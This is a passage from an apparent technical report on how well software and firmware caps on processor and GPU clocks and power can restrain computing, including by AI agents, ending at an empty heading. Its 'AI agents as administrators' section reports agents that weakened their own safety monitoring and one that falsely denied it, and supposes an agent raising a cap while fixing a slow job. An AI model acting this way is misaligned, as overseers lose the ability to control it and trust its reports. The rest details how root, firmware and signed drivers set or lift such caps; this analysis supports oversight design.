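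Some guests can control the physical clock. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets the guest's operating system choose P-states on certain types of virtual machine. In a demonstration in AWS's *Processor state control for your Amazon EC2 AL2 instance*, two busy cores ran at about 3.45 GHz with turbo speeds allowed and at 2.90 GHz, about 16% slower, after the guest's administrator turned turbo off. But machines built on AWS's newer Nitro system do not let guests control P-states, according to an undated answer on the company's support forum, AWS re:Post.

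AWS also rents out whole physical machines, which it calls bare-metal instances. AWS's *Instances built on the Amazon Nitro System* recommends them for work that needs full access to the host's hardware. A customer who rents one is much closer to being a host operator, so a cap set in an operating system that the customer can replace is no longer reliable. Whether a cloud customer can lift a limit therefore depends on what the provider rents out.

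An operating-system cap on the host can thus hold against a tenant but fail against the host's own operator. AWS says on its engineering blog that even Nitro's operators have only a restricted set of commands and that "there is no equivalent of a 'root' user". If so, an individual employee may be unable to lift a limit that those commands do not cover. AWS as a company still controls the system's software and can update it while customers' machines run, so it can remove the limit whenever it chooses.

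### AI agents as administrators

An AI agent running in a guest without power controls cannot raise the host's limits, even if it rewrites everything inside that guest. If the agent administers the host itself, it can change cpufreq's limits and any unlocked power limits by ordinary, documented means, even if lockdown keeps it from writing to the registers directly.

An agent cannot open a server's firmware menu in person, so it is more like a hired administrator than an owner. But if it has a password for the server's service processor, whether its developer supplied the password or the agent found it in a file, it can change the firmware settings remotely, as an owner could.

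Some evidence suggests that agents will remove safeguards when they can. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two incidents, disclosed in October, in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring after interpreting routine coding instructions as permission. It also reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

Neither incident involved a frequency cap or a power limit. Two cases are too few to show how often agents behave this way, and neither shows that an agent would seek more computing power for itself. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour but thinks it may be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents kept working on their tasks and were not pursuing a hidden aim.

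Even if the benign explanation is correct, a cap that the agent can change is at risk. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a job is running slowly. The agent finds a low frequency limit and reads in Linux's documentation that low limits from the BIOS are often mistakes. It might then see raising the limit as part of the repair. A written instruction to leave the cap alone would help, but in both of OpenAI's cases the agent considered whether to preserve the monitoring and then weakened it anyway.

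The false denial suggests that anyone who relies on a cap should measure the processor's actual speed from the host, using an account the agent cannot reach, instead of depending on the agent's report. An operating-system cap on the same machine offers little protection against an AI model with the broad software access that Ma and colleagues assume.

### When a software cap is adequate

A software cap is adequate when the party it limits has no privileges on the host and the host's operator wants to keep the cap. A university can cap students' jobs on a shared server, and a cloud company can sell a slower virtual machine at a lower price. An AI developer can slow down an agent running in a virtual machine if it keeps the host's passwords from the agent. All three caps also depend on the software that separates users or virtual machines, since a serious flaw in that software could give the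 limited party control of the host.

An operator may stop wanting the cap. An AI developer that slows its own agents for safety may want the speed back when a deadline or a competitor is close, and its staff can raise the limit in seconds. A firm under an export restriction already wants the cap gone, and it controls the host that enforces it.

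## What changes when firmware locks the limit at start-up?

Root can normally raise a processor's power limit, even on a machine with kernel lockdown. Firmware can prevent this by locking the limit before the operating system starts. The clearest example is Intel's Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), which keeps a processor's average power below a set wattage. RAPL can limit the whole processor package, the cores inside it and, on servers, memory. A GPU on a separate card has its own controls, so a RAPL lock does not limit it.

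### How RAPL slows a processor

Most Intel processors hold two power limits for the package in a single register. The long-term limit, PL1, applies to average power over a period that usually lasts seconds. The short-term limit, PL2, is higher and caps brief bursts.

The long-term limit uses a moving average that gives recent power the most weight. A setting called Tau, measured in seconds, controls how quickly older readings lose their influence. For a processor drawing constant power, the time until the average reaches the limit is approximately

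t = Tau × ln((P − A) / (P − L))

where P is the power during the burst, A is the average beforehand and L is the long-term limit.

A datasheet from Intel (2026) gives one laptop processor a base power of 15 watts, a default short-term limit 1.25 times the long-term one, and a recommended Tau of 28 seconds. Suppose the long-term limit is 15 watts, the processor has been averaging 3 watts, and a demanding program pushes it to 18.75:

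28 × ln((18.75 − 3) / (18.75 − 15)) ≈ 40 seconds

The burst therefore lasts longer than Tau, which Intel confirms can happen. With the hardware's default Tau of 1 second, the burst would last about 1.4 seconds.

The processor then lowers its clocks until its average power stays within the limit. For the same laptop chip, Intel lists a speed of 2.5 GHz for the main cores at 28 watts, 1.5 GHz at 15 watts and 1.0 GHz at 10 watts, all under a demanding test workload. Lighter work can run faster at the same power.

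The limits are not exact. Power can exceed the short-term limit for up to 10 milliseconds, and after a change of settings the processor may need three to five times Tau to settle, or 84 to 140 seconds when Tau is 28 seconds. The two limits use different algorithms, and Intel shares the details only under a non-disclosure agreement, according to *Intel Overview*, the documentation for Variorum, a software library for controlling processor power.

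### What root can do without the lock

In *How to Increase Energy Efficiency with a Single Linux Command*, Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte (2025) tested a Dell R740 server on which root could change the power limits. Each of its two processors started with a long-term limit of 150 watts and a short-term limit of 180 watts. They used a short script to set both limits to values between 70 and 180 watts.

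The power limits were meant to save energy, and often did. With a limit of 120 watts and every core in use, a compute-heavy benchmark became 9% more energy-efficient and lost 7% of its performance. With a limit of 90 watts and 26 cores in use, a memory-heavy benchmark became 25% more energy-efficient and lost less than 5% of its performance.

But the same script could also raise the long-term limit from 150 to 180 watts. Two of the three benchmarks examined closely ran faster than in the default configuration in some tests, mostly with high limits and many active cores. The gains were below 10%, so the default limit slowed this server only slightly. If the limit were set much lower to restrain the machine, a root user could gain more speed by raising it.

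### The lock bit

The lock is the last bit of the 64-bit register. According to Intel's manual, when this bit is 1, the processor ignores all writes to the register until the next reset. A datasheet for Intel's 12th-generation Core processors likewise says that every setting in the register becomes read-only once the lock is on.

A firmware lock is a stronger barrier than file permissions or kernel lockdown because the processor enforces it. Root could replace the Linux kernel with a modified one, but the processor would also ignore the new kernel's writes to the locked limit.

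The standard Linux kernel does not normally try to change a locked limit. Zhang (2023, *powercap/intel_rapl*) changed the RAPL driver to check for locks when it starts. If someone later tries to change a locked limit, the driver returns a permission error and logs that the limit is "locked by BIOS". Syrjälä (*powercap*) later downgraded this message from a warning to a debug message because "the user can't do anything about this".

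A program may be unable to detect the lock until it tries to change the limit. In *powercap/intel_rapl*, a mailing-list discussion of the driver, Pandruvada (2023) wrote that software outside the kernel had no way to check the lock bit. Developers of thermald, a Linux program that manages processor heat, had to add code to stop it from trying to change locked limits. An administrator with direct access to the processor's registers can still read the bit, as several forum users did.

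### Decoding a locked register

sbhal1, in *Reset MSR_PKG_POWER_LIMIT Lock (63) bit*, a post on Intel's support forum, reported this value from both processors in a server with Xeon E5-2650 v3 chips:

0x800683f0005a8348

The prefix "0x" marks a hexadecimal number. Each hexadecimal digit represents four bits, so the sixteen digits cover the whole 64-bit register. Intel numbers the bits from right to left, starting at zero, so the table begins with the last four digits.

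| Digits | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 8348 | 0–15 | Long-term limit on, at 105 watts |
| 005a | 16–31 | Long-term window of about 10 seconds, clamping off |
| 83f0 | 32–47 | Short-term limit on, at 126 watts |
| 8006 | 48–63 | Short-term window of about 8 milliseconds, clamping off, lock on |

In the digits 8348, the 8 comes from the bit that turns on the long-term limit. The remaining digits, 348, equal 840 in decimal. Intel's default unit is an eighth of a watt, so the limit is

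840 ÷ 8 = 105 watts

The short-term limit works the same way. Hexadecimal 3f0 equals 1,008, and

1,008 ÷ 8 = 126 watts

Each time window occupies seven bits, which Intel divides into a five-bit number Y and a two-bit number Z:

window = 2^Y × (1 + Z/4) × time unit

The default time unit is 976 microseconds. For the long-term limit, Y is 13 and Z is 1, which gives 8,192 × 1.25 × 976 microseconds, or about 10 seconds. For the short-term limit, Y is 3 and Z is 0, which gives 7.8 milliseconds.

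These results assume the default units, because sbhal1 did not post the separate register that records them. The results fit Intel's datasheet for an earlier generation of the same Xeon family. Intel recommends a short-term limit typically 20% above the long-term one, and 126 is exactly 20% more than 105. Both windows also fall within the datasheet's ranges of 250 milliseconds to 40 seconds for the long-term limit and 3 to 10 milliseconds for the short-term limit.

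When the clamping bits are set, the processor can meet the power limit by going below the P-state that the operating system requested. On paper, with clamping off, the processor might exceed even a locked limit if the operating system requests a high frequency. Anyone who wants a firm compute ceiling should check these bits as well as the wattage.

### Administrators who could not change the limit

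According to the post, the lock prevented sbhal1 from lowering the limit, "making it impossible to power cap the machine", and sbhal1 could not find a BIOS setting to remove the lock.

Other administrators reported similar problems. *Unlocking RAPL in BIOS for Energy limiting* (sshuk, 2017) describes an attempt to run energy-saving tests on Dell T630 servers. The package limit was locked, and changing a BIOS setting to let the operating system manage energy did not help. sshuk could change a separate limit for the cores, but this had no effect on energy use. Another forum user, jk123, found the lock on a newer Xeon Gold 5420+ and asked how to stop it from being set at start-up. Intel's support staff replied with links to general tuning guides, then closed the case when jk123 did not respond.

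These anecdotes come from people who went online because they had a problem, so they do not show how common the lock is. In a forum thread started by Dave, a user called Kevin reported being unable to set a limit despite having root privileges. The error message Kevin quoted appears to come from a text editor, so the editor, rather than a firmware lock, may have caused the failure. Two other people in the thread explicitly described BIOS locks.

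The accounts agree with Intel's documentation about what the lock does. They also show that the lock has a drawback, because it blocks reductions as well as increases. Owners who want to save electricity may still be able to lower the policy maximum in cpufreq, but they lose the more direct option of setting a limit in watts. A better compute ceiling would let the operator lower the limit freely and prevent only increases above a fixed maximum.

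Sometimes software cannot turn off a limit even when it can change other parts of the register. In *Disabling RAPL*, Korkmaz could turn off clamping for both limits but could not turn off the long-term limit. John McCalpin, an experienced forum member, suspected another level of control in the BIOS and complained that Intel's manual was unclear about which bits the lock covered. Another possible explanation, from Variorum's documentation, is that processors now ignore the bits for turning limits on and off. If an administrator writes zeros to the whole register, the processor tries to meet a limit of zero watts, or the lowest value it supports.

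Intel's developers encountered the same behaviour. *Do not change CLAMPING bit if ENABLE bit cannot be changed* (Wysocki, 2025) discusses a patch in which Zhang explained that some platforms do not let software turn off the long-term limit. When a user tried, Linux left the limit on but accidentally turned off clamping. The patch was meant to stop this.

### Separate locks for each limit

On older interfaces, one lock covers every limit in the register. Intel's newer interface, the Topology Aware Register and PM Capsule Interface (TPMI), gives each limit its own register and lock. Zhang presents TPMI mainly as a way to simplify software. Programs no longer have to run on a particular processor core to reach its registers, and Linux needs less code for individual processor models.

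The older design remains in use. In *Fix RAPL PMU access from non-lead CPUs*, Sathyanarayanan (2026) tested a Linux change on Granite Rapids, a server platform with TPMI, and on Panther Lake, a laptop platform that still uses the older registers.

When limits have separate locks, firmware can fix one and leave another adjustable. If it locks only the long-term limit, root can change how high short bursts go, but average power should still stay below the locked value. If it locks only the short-term limit, root may be able to raise the long-term limit and run at burst power continuously. An inspector therefore has to check every relevant limit.

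TPMI can also lock a whole feature. Pandruvada (2023), in *platform/x86/intel/tpmi*, added a way for Linux to check whether the platform has disabled a power-management feature or locked the interface for changing it. If the whole interface were locked, the separate limit locks would not matter.

Some processors have several ways to change the same kind of limit. Intel's 2026 datasheet lists processor registers, memory-mapped registers and a separate hardware connection as ways to change power settings while the machine is running. A manufacturer that wants to lock a limit has to consider all of them.

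### Settings, passwords and updates

Restarting the machine clears the lock, but firmware runs before the operating system and can set the lock again. Restarting therefore doesn't help an administrator who has only root access, though it could help someone who can change what the firmware does.

On some machines, whoever controls the firmware menu can choose a new limit before the lock takes effect. A manual from Tyan, a maker of server motherboards, lists a "Platform Power Limit Lock" setting that an administrator can enable or disable. It covers a register for the platform's power limit, and unlocking that register requires a reset. The same menu contains the processor's long-term and short-term limits and its maximum speeds for different numbers of active cores.

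Like Secure Boot, a firmware password can keep a hired administrator out of these settings, but it does not stop the owner who chose it. It also protects less when other people can open the machine and reach the motherboard.

Other machines have no menu option for the lock, so the manufacturer decides whether the owner can change the limit. One participant in Dave's forum thread had been told that the only solution was a different BIOS version that left the lock bit off.

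Signed firmware is meant to stop owners from writing their own replacement. Intel lists Boot Guard and BIOS Guard among the security technologies in its 2026 laptop processor. Boot Guard can check the firmware's signature before the firmware runs, and BIOS Guard helps prevent unauthorised changes to the chip that stores it. Computer manufacturers have to configure these protections, so a machine may not use them even if its processor includes them.

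Even when signature checks work, signed firmware can include a menu option for raising the limit. To stop the machine's owner from raising it, the manufacturer would have to leave out that option and make sure every firmware version the machine accepts enforces the same limit. The manufacturer could still sign a new version with a higher limit, so the restriction would depend on its continued cooperation.

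Some AMD servers also have a limit that the firmware menu cannot override. Lenovo's *CPU Configuration* explains that an administrator can adjust an AMD processor's configurable thermal design power, a power target in watts, only before the operating system starts. The administrator can choose a target below the allowed maximum, but the system reduces any higher value to that maximum. This is closer than Intel's lock to a ceiling that can be lowered but not raised, although the maximum is part of the product's normal specification and may be too high to serve as a safety limit.

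### Management controllers

The service processor that gives remote access to a server's firmware menu is also called a management controller. Dell's version, iDRAC, comes with every PowerEdge server. Administrators can use it to configure the BIOS and install firmware updates remotely, according to Dell's *Server Power Consumption Reporting and Management*.

Anyone with the right iDRAC account could change any power-limit settings that the BIOS offers and restart the server. The firmware would then lock the new values as securely as the old ones.

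The controller can also enforce its own power cap. Dell's *PowerEdge* guide describes a power-cap policy that requires a higher-tier iDRAC licence. In an example from Dell's manual for an older version of iDRAC, an administrator caps a whole server at 525 watts, and the system adjusts its performance to stay below that limit. iDRAC may be unable to maintain a cap below the recommended minimum.

Other controllers offer more specific policies. EnGenius' *Setting Power and Resource Policies* describes a system that can cap the whole platform, the processor or the memory. It can log a breach or shut the server down. A shutdown would restrict an operator more than slowing the processor.

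On the older Xeon family, the controller can send power limits directly to the processor through the Platform Environment Control Interface (PECI), a connection separate from the operating system. Intel also lets the controller use PECI to set a limit for the cores and their shared cache. An owner could use PECI to cap a server without letting its root user change the cap, but would also have to stop software on the server from sending administrative commands to the controller.

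PECI can help an inspector check whether a limit has any effect. One of its counters records how long the processor has run in a lower power state than the operating system requested. If the counter barely rises during heavy work, the limit may be too high to slow the machine. The controller can read this counter without relying on the operating system, but the inspector still has to trust the controller's firmware and the people who can update it.

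## Who controls the clocks and power of a GPU?

A cpufreq cap or a locked RAPL limit does little to slow AI work on a server with GPUs. The host processor prepares data and starts jobs, but the GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic and have their own clocks, power limits and firmware. Suppose each step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds, and the GPUs spend 2 of those waiting for the host. Halving the host's speed would add about 2 milliseconds to the step, while halving the GPUs' speed could add up to 98 milliseconds.

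The host matters more for some kinds of work. A GPU running a small model that answers one request at a time may have to wait for the host to issue each instruction. An AI agent that spends hours compiling and testing software does much of that work on CPU cores. But a cap on training a large model, or on serving one to many users, has to limit the GPU.

Different people may also control the host processor and the GPU. A cloud customer usually cannot change the host processor's speed from inside a virtual machine. But cloud companies often assign whole GPUs to a virtual machine, and the GPU's driver then runs inside it. A customer with root access to that virtual machine may be able to change the GPU's clocks.

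### NVIDIA's documented controls

NVIDIA names each generation of its GPUs. The older ones are Kepler (2012), Maxwell (2014), Pascal (2016), Volta (2017), Turing (2018) and Ampere (2020). Later generations include Ada (used in the GeForce RTX 40 gaming cards), Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin.

Administrators usually change an NVIDIA GPU's clock speed with nvidia-smi. According to NVIDIA's manual, the root user can lock the main clock to a range or a single speed, and the GPU uses the closest speed it can. The default locking mode matches the requested speed most accurately. A second mode is slightly less accurate but lets the GPU do more work per watt in some applications.

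Memory has a separate clock, which matters for work that spends most of its time moving data. On most recent chips, root can lock this clock immediately, but on Hopper the lock takes effect only when the GPU next starts up.

Root can also set a power limit in watts. On modules that combine a GPU with a host processor, the limit can apply to the GPU alone or to the whole module. Root can set a target temperature too, which can slow the GPU indirectly.

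NVIDIA added another control for Rubin and later chips. A GPU has a curve that pairs each voltage with a clock frequency, and the new control shifts this curve down by a set offset. For example, an offset of −100 MHz reduces a 2,000 MHz point on the curve to 1,900 MHz at the same voltage. The offset must be negative, so it cannot overclock the chip. However, NVIDIA mentions no lock in its description of the control, so root can presumably choose a smaller offset later.

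| Control | Chips | Needs root | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main clock lock | Volta and newer | Yes | Until a restart or driver reload |
| Immediate memory clock lock | Ampere and newer, except Hopper | Yes | Until a restart or driver reload |
| Power limit | Supported cards from Kepler onwards | Yes | Until a restart or driver unload |
| Negative clock offset | Rubin and newer | Yes | Not stated |

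Root can also return the clocks to their defaults without restarting. As with cpufreq, a permanent cap needs a service that reapplies it.

A power limit can disappear without anyone removing it. On Linux, the driver may unload when the last program using the GPU closes, and NVIDIA's *Device Commands*, a guide for programmers, warns that the limit is then lost. Root can keep the driver loaded by turning on "persistence mode", but that setting is lost at the next restart. Some other NVIDIA settings, such as the switch for error-correcting memory, do survive a restart.

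Root can use an NVIDIA function to give ordinary users access to certain restricted controls until the driver unloads. By default, ordinary users can already change automatic boosting on supported cards, though root can forbid this. Automatic boosting is an older feature that raises the clock when temperatures allow. On Pascal and later chips, boosting depends instead on "application clocks", which NVIDIA plans to remove in version 14.0 of CUDA, its programming platform.

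As with cpufreq, an administrator can also delegate control of GPU limits through a background service, so anyone checking who can lift a GPU cap has to consider who can use that service as well as who knows the root password.

### Who sets the range of power limits?

The nvidia-smi program accepts a power limit only if it falls between a minimum and a maximum that the card reports. This range normally comes from the card's video BIOS, a firmware image stored on the card. The manufacturer chooses the values to suit the card's cooling and power supply, so two gaming cards with the same GPU can have different maximums.

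NVIDIA's documented controls let root lower the top of the range but not raise it. The adjustable power target on AMD's server processors works similarly. On recent cards, signature checks are meant to stop owners from editing the video BIOS to widen the range.

But manufacturers usually set the maximum power limit at or above the card's normal rated power. Suppose a GPU has a range of 300 to 700 watts and a default of 700. A company that wants to restrain an AI system might set the limit to 350 watts, but a user or program with root access could raise it back to 700, which is still within the approved range. To prevent any increase above 350 watts, the manufacturer would have to supply cards whose reported maximum was 350.

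Even then, the ceiling would be in watts, which restrain computation less tightly than a clock cap does.

### AMD's controls

AMD's Linux driver, amdgpu, offers similar controls. It shows the current power cap in a file, along with the lowest and highest caps the card supports, and root can write a new cap within that range. Root can also hold the GPU at its lowest or highest performance level or restrict it to selected clock speeds. OverDrive, a feature that is normally off, lets root adjust clocks and voltages within a separate range. A restart clears these settings too.

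The amdgpu driver is open source and part of the standard Linux kernel, so an administrator can read and modify the code that handles these requests. However, much of the GPU's power management runs in firmware on a controller inside the chip. AMD supplies this firmware without source code and, on recent chips, signs it, so controlling the driver does not give an administrator full control of the GPU.

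### Signed firmware and the GPU System Processor

A GPU contains several small processors besides the units that do its main arithmetic. In many NVIDIA chips, one of these, the power management unit, changes the clocks and voltages and controls the fan. The driver loads this unit's firmware each time the GPU starts.

On older chips, independent developers could write their own firmware for this unit. According to Airlie's *nouveau*, slides from a 2022 conference talk, that changed in 2014 with the second generation of Maxwell chips. The GPU now lets firmware use certain protected functions, including clock control, only if NVIDIA has signed the firmware. Root can still load unsigned code, but that code cannot change the clocks.

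NVIDIA keeps the private key that makes these signatures, and the chip can verify them without containing that key. Someone who takes over the kernel or reads the entire driver still cannot sign new firmware.

NVIDIA later moved many more functions behind the same barrier. Its chips from Turing onwards contain a larger controller called the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to Airlie's slides, NVIDIA began using the GSP's firmware with its R515 driver, initially only for data-centre GPUs, and moved most of the driver's proprietary functions into that firmware.

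This allowed NVIDIA to publish much of its kernel driver in May 2022. As Airlie put it, the company had moved the "secrets" to the GSP. TechSpot reported that the open modules do not support Maxwell, Pascal or Volta chips, so owners of those cards have to use the closed driver if they want NVIDIA's own software.

An administrator can modify the open driver, but the code that manages the GPU's power now runs mostly in signed firmware on the GSP, which carries out the driver's requests. The administrator can still raise a cap if the firmware accepts the request. If NVIDIA signed only firmware that enforced a maximum clock speed, an administrator could not exceed it just by rewriting the driver. This limit would need no new throttling circuits, but the GPU would also have to reject older signed firmware that lacked it.

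### Nouveau and the missing firmware

Nouveau is an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs. Its developers started in 2007 and reverse-engineered the chips because NVIDIA provided little help. They added "reclocking", which raises a GPU above its low start-up speed, for many Kepler and first-generation Maxwell cards.

The signature requirement stopped this work on newer desktop cards. At first, Nouveau could not even use their graphics acceleration. At the end of 2015, Phoronix, a website that tests Linux hardware, left the whole GeForce GTX 900 series out of its article *NVIDIA vs. Nouveau Linux Driver Performance With Extra Kepler Re-Clocking Patches* because NVIDIA had not yet released the signed firmware that acceleration required.

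NVIDIA then released firmware that allowed acceleration but not reclocking. Phoronix's *Nouveau Open-Source NVIDIA Tests On Linux 4.8, Mesa 12.1-dev* reports that by Linux 4.8 in 2016, GTX 900 cards could run accelerated graphics under Nouveau, but developers still could not raise the cards' clocks.

The next generation, Pascal, had the same problem. Herbst and Peres (2017) reported in *Nouveau Status update* that NVIDIA had released graphics firmware for most Pascal chips about a year after launch, but not the power-management firmware. Without it, Nouveau could not control the clocks or the fans. According to Phoronix's *Trying Out Nouveau's Accelerated Pascal Support With DRM-Next, Mesa 17.2-dev*, the cards stayed at the frequencies their video BIOS set at start-up, which were "quite low" on newer GPUs.

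Michael Larabel, who runs Phoronix, measured the effect in *Nouveau Git Maxwell vs. NVIDIA Linux Driver* in January 2017. He tested the first-generation Maxwell GTX 750 Ti, which Nouveau could reclock, and the second-generation GTX 980, which it could not. The table gives some of his results in frames per second, with Nouveau's speed as a percentage of the NVIDIA driver's.

| Game | GTX 750 Ti: Nouveau / NVIDIA | Percentage | GTX 980: Nouveau / NVIDIA | Percentage |
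|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xonotic, ultra quality | 188 / 230 | 82% | 86 / 285 | 30% |
| Portal | 205 / 294 | 70% | 79 / 772 | 10% |
| Counter-Strike: Global Offensive | 59 / 119 | 50% | 34 / 203 | 17% |
| Dota 2 | 25 / 74 | 34% | 8.7 / 129 | 7% |

In all four games, the GTX 980 was faster than the GTX 750 Ti with NVIDIA's driver but slower with Nouveau.

Clock speed does not explain the whole gap between the drivers, because Nouveau was also slower on the GTX 750 Ti. That card gives a rough way to separate the two causes. In Xonotic, Nouveau reached 82% of the speed of NVIDIA's driver on the GTX 750 Ti. If it had been equally efficient on a GTX 980 at normal clocks, it would have produced

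0.82 × 285 ≈ 234 frames per second

The actual figure was 86, or about 2.7 times slower. The same calculation gives about 6.8 times slower for Portal, 2.9 for Counter-Strike and 5.1 for Dota 2. These are estimates, since Nouveau may have used the GTX 980 less efficiently for other reasons, but low clocks probably caused much of the difference.

Larabel found large gaps on Pascal cards too. In April 2017 tests with Counter-Strike, published as *GTX 1000 Series Nouveau Pascal*, a GTX 1080 produced 32 frames per second with Nouveau and 295 with NVIDIA's driver. With NVIDIA's driver, the GTX 1060, 1070 and 1080 performed almost the same, which suggests that something other than the GPU was limiting the faster cards. The GPU's own loss of speed under Nouveau may therefore have been greater than this test showed. In Portal, the GTX 1080 was about 20 times faster with NVIDIA's driver.

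The missing firmware also discouraged other work on Nouveau. Airlie's slides describe the driver in 2022 as stagnating, with one full-time developer. Companies had hired other developers away. Without reclocking, it was hard to justify spending time on the driver, so the developers had not put much effort into optimising its graphics code.

### How strong was the barrier?

Nouveau's developers wrote their own driver and had complete control of the kernel, but signed firmware kept them from controlling the clocks of new desktop cards from 2014 until late 2023, when control through the GSP became available for Turing and later chips. *Nouveau*, the project's status page, reported "little hope" of reclocking on second-generation Maxwell and newer GPUs because of the signature requirement.

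The case is good evidence that a signature check inside a device can stop a privileged operator who lacks the key. Like these developers, an AI agent with root would start without the key, and it would not find the key even in a full copy of the driver's source code.

It also helped that the cards started at a low clock that only signed firmware could raise. Without that firmware, they stayed slow. With NVIDIA's ordinary clock locks and power limits, the GPU instead returns to its usual defaults when the driver reloads, and an administrator has to apply the cap again.

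But the Nouveau developers had less reason to break the signature check than a company under an export restriction might have. Owners of the affected cards could already get full speed by installing NVIDIA's own driver. The developers wanted an open driver that Linux distributors could legally include, and breaking the check would not necessarily have given them one, because licensing was also an obstacle. Herbst and Peres noted that some signed firmware was publicly accessible, but that others were not allowed to redistribute it.

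They also had little money and few people, so their failure to gain control of the clocks does not show that a state or large company with specialist equipment and years to work would have failed. NVIDIA's later limit on cryptocurrency mining is a better test of what happens when people can profit from removing a restriction.

The barrier did not apply to every chip of the period. In August 2025, Kling (2025), in *[PATCH v2] drm/nouveau*, added reclocking for a Pascal GPU built into one of NVIDIA's Tegra chips, which combine a processor and a GPU. A separate controller manages the clock on that chip, so Nouveau only has to request a speed. Kling's code offers 13 settings from about 115 to 1,301 MHz. Root can therefore change the clock on some GPUs of a generation but not others, depending on which controller manages the clock and which requests it accepts.

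### NVIDIA's firmware restores clock control

Nouveau regained access to higher clocks on newer cards by using NVIDIA's GSP firmware. Developers added support for the firmware in late 2023, for Linux 6.7. According to Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7*, it takes over nearly all of the GPU's start-up and power management. At first, Linux used it by default only on Ada cards, but users could also turn it on for Turing and Ampere.

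*A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023) covers a talk in which Airlie said the kernel could now run NVIDIA GPUs at full speed, as NVIDIA's own driver did. NVIDIA also allowed Linux distributors to include the firmware, which removed the licensing problem that had affected some earlier files.

Relying on NVIDIA's GSP firmware had drawbacks for Nouveau's developers. Each GPU needed two firmware files of 20 to 30 megabytes. NVIDIA had not documented many of the firmware's functions and could change how they worked from one version to the next. Nouveau's first GSP version also lacked working sensors, so an inspector could not have used it to check a card's temperature or power use.

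Nouveau became more dependent on NVIDIA as a result. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* explains that the GSP firmware is optional on RTX 20 and 30 cards, although Nouveau needs it to raise their clocks. Nouveau cannot work without it on the RTX 40 series and later. Nouveau's developers gained clock control because NVIDIA supplied signed code that accepts their requests, and they still cannot write a replacement.

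Older cards did not benefit, because Maxwell, Pascal and Volta chips have no GSP. LXer's *NVIDIA GTX 980 Through RTX 5080* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's 590 series of Linux drivers dropped support for the GeForce 900 and 10 series, which are among these older cards, and left them on an older driver branch. Anyone who wants to run one of these desktop cards at full speed therefore depends on a branch that is no longer part of NVIDIA's main line of development.

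### Nova and the position in 2026

Nova, an open-source driver written in Rust, will probably succeed Nouveau for newer GPUs. It relies on the GSP from the start. NVIDIA engineers contribute to it, including Tabi (2026), in *[PATCH v7 00/12] gpu*, who in January posted code that added basic support for starting the GSP on Turing chips. Support for GA100, the chip in the Ampere data-centre GPU, was still incomplete.

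A log from March shows how the driver and firmware divide the work. Chorynski (2026) quotes the log, which is from a successful test on a GeForce GTX 1650, in the mailing-list discussion of a later version of Tabi's patches. Nova read the card's video BIOS and set aside a protected area of memory. It then used a security processor inside the GPU to load the firmware that starts the GSP. After the GSP sent a message confirming that it was running, Nova requested basic information about the card and received its name.

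Work on Nova continued through the summer. In an August Czech news report, *Ovladač Nvidia Nova s novinkami pro jádro Linux 7.3*, Ježek describes improvements to the start-up process and to support for Hopper and Blackwell chips. Ježek also reports that many people at NVIDIA now work on the driver.

*Nouveau vs. NVIDIA R595 Linux Driver For Workstation Graphics Performance* (LinuxBot, 2026), which summarizes tests that Phoronix ran in May, describes NVIDIA's official driver as the best option for the company's workstation cards. Nouveau was still improving, and users were still waiting for Nova to replace the existing drivers.

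Open drivers make it easier for administrators to see and change the requests the kernel sends to a GPU, but they do not let administrators change the GSP's signed firmware. A limit that exists only in the driver is much weaker than one the firmware enforces. In December 2026, Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* reported on an experimental replacement driver whose developers say it removes several of NVIDIA's software restrictions and speeds up the memory of one older data-centre GPU.

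## How have firmware limits failed, and what does physical possession change?

In February 2021, NVIDIA introduced a limit that many of its customers had a financial reason to remove. Cryptocurrency miners earn money by using computers to make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. A graphics card's hash rate is its number of guesses per second. GPUs were good at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and miners were buying graphics cards faster than NVIDIA could supply them.

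NVIDIA's blog post *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the new GeForce RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Miners could instead buy a separate line of cards, which were useless to gamers because they had no display outputs.

### What enforced the mining limiter

The card's drivers reduced the hash rate when they detected specific features of Ethereum mining. Because computer owners can normally choose which driver to install, people asked whether a different driver would remove the limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia*, company spokesperson Brian Del Rizzo replied, "It's not just a driver thing," and described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes a similar assurance that "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from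 the driver."

NVIDIA published few technical details. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the company relied on signature checks for both the firmware and the driver to stop owners from using a driver with the limiter edited out. But the signed driver still had to recognise mining, so the limit could fail if NVIDIA signed a driver that did this poorly or not at all.

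Unlike a clock cap, the limiter slowed one kind of work without slowing games. Ethereum mining was easy to target because it consists almost entirely of reading memory in random order, which few other programs do. Cards could still mine some other cryptocurrencies at full speed.

### NVIDIA's mistake

The first version of NVIDIA's Ethereum mining limiter failed less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale. NVIDIA had released a test driver to developers and members of a Windows preview programme, and two hardware news sites found that it let the card mine at full speed. The company withdrew the driver and confirmed that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limiter in some configurations.

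By then, other people had copies. The card accepted the driver because it carried a genuine NVIDIA signature, and the driver had no expiry date. Smith concluded that miners who used Windows could keep running it indefinitely. The damage was limited because large mining operations generally preferred Linux and some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

Nobody had to break the signature check or steal a key. A signature shows who approved a piece of software, but not whether it still contains the limit.

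### How long the later versions lasted

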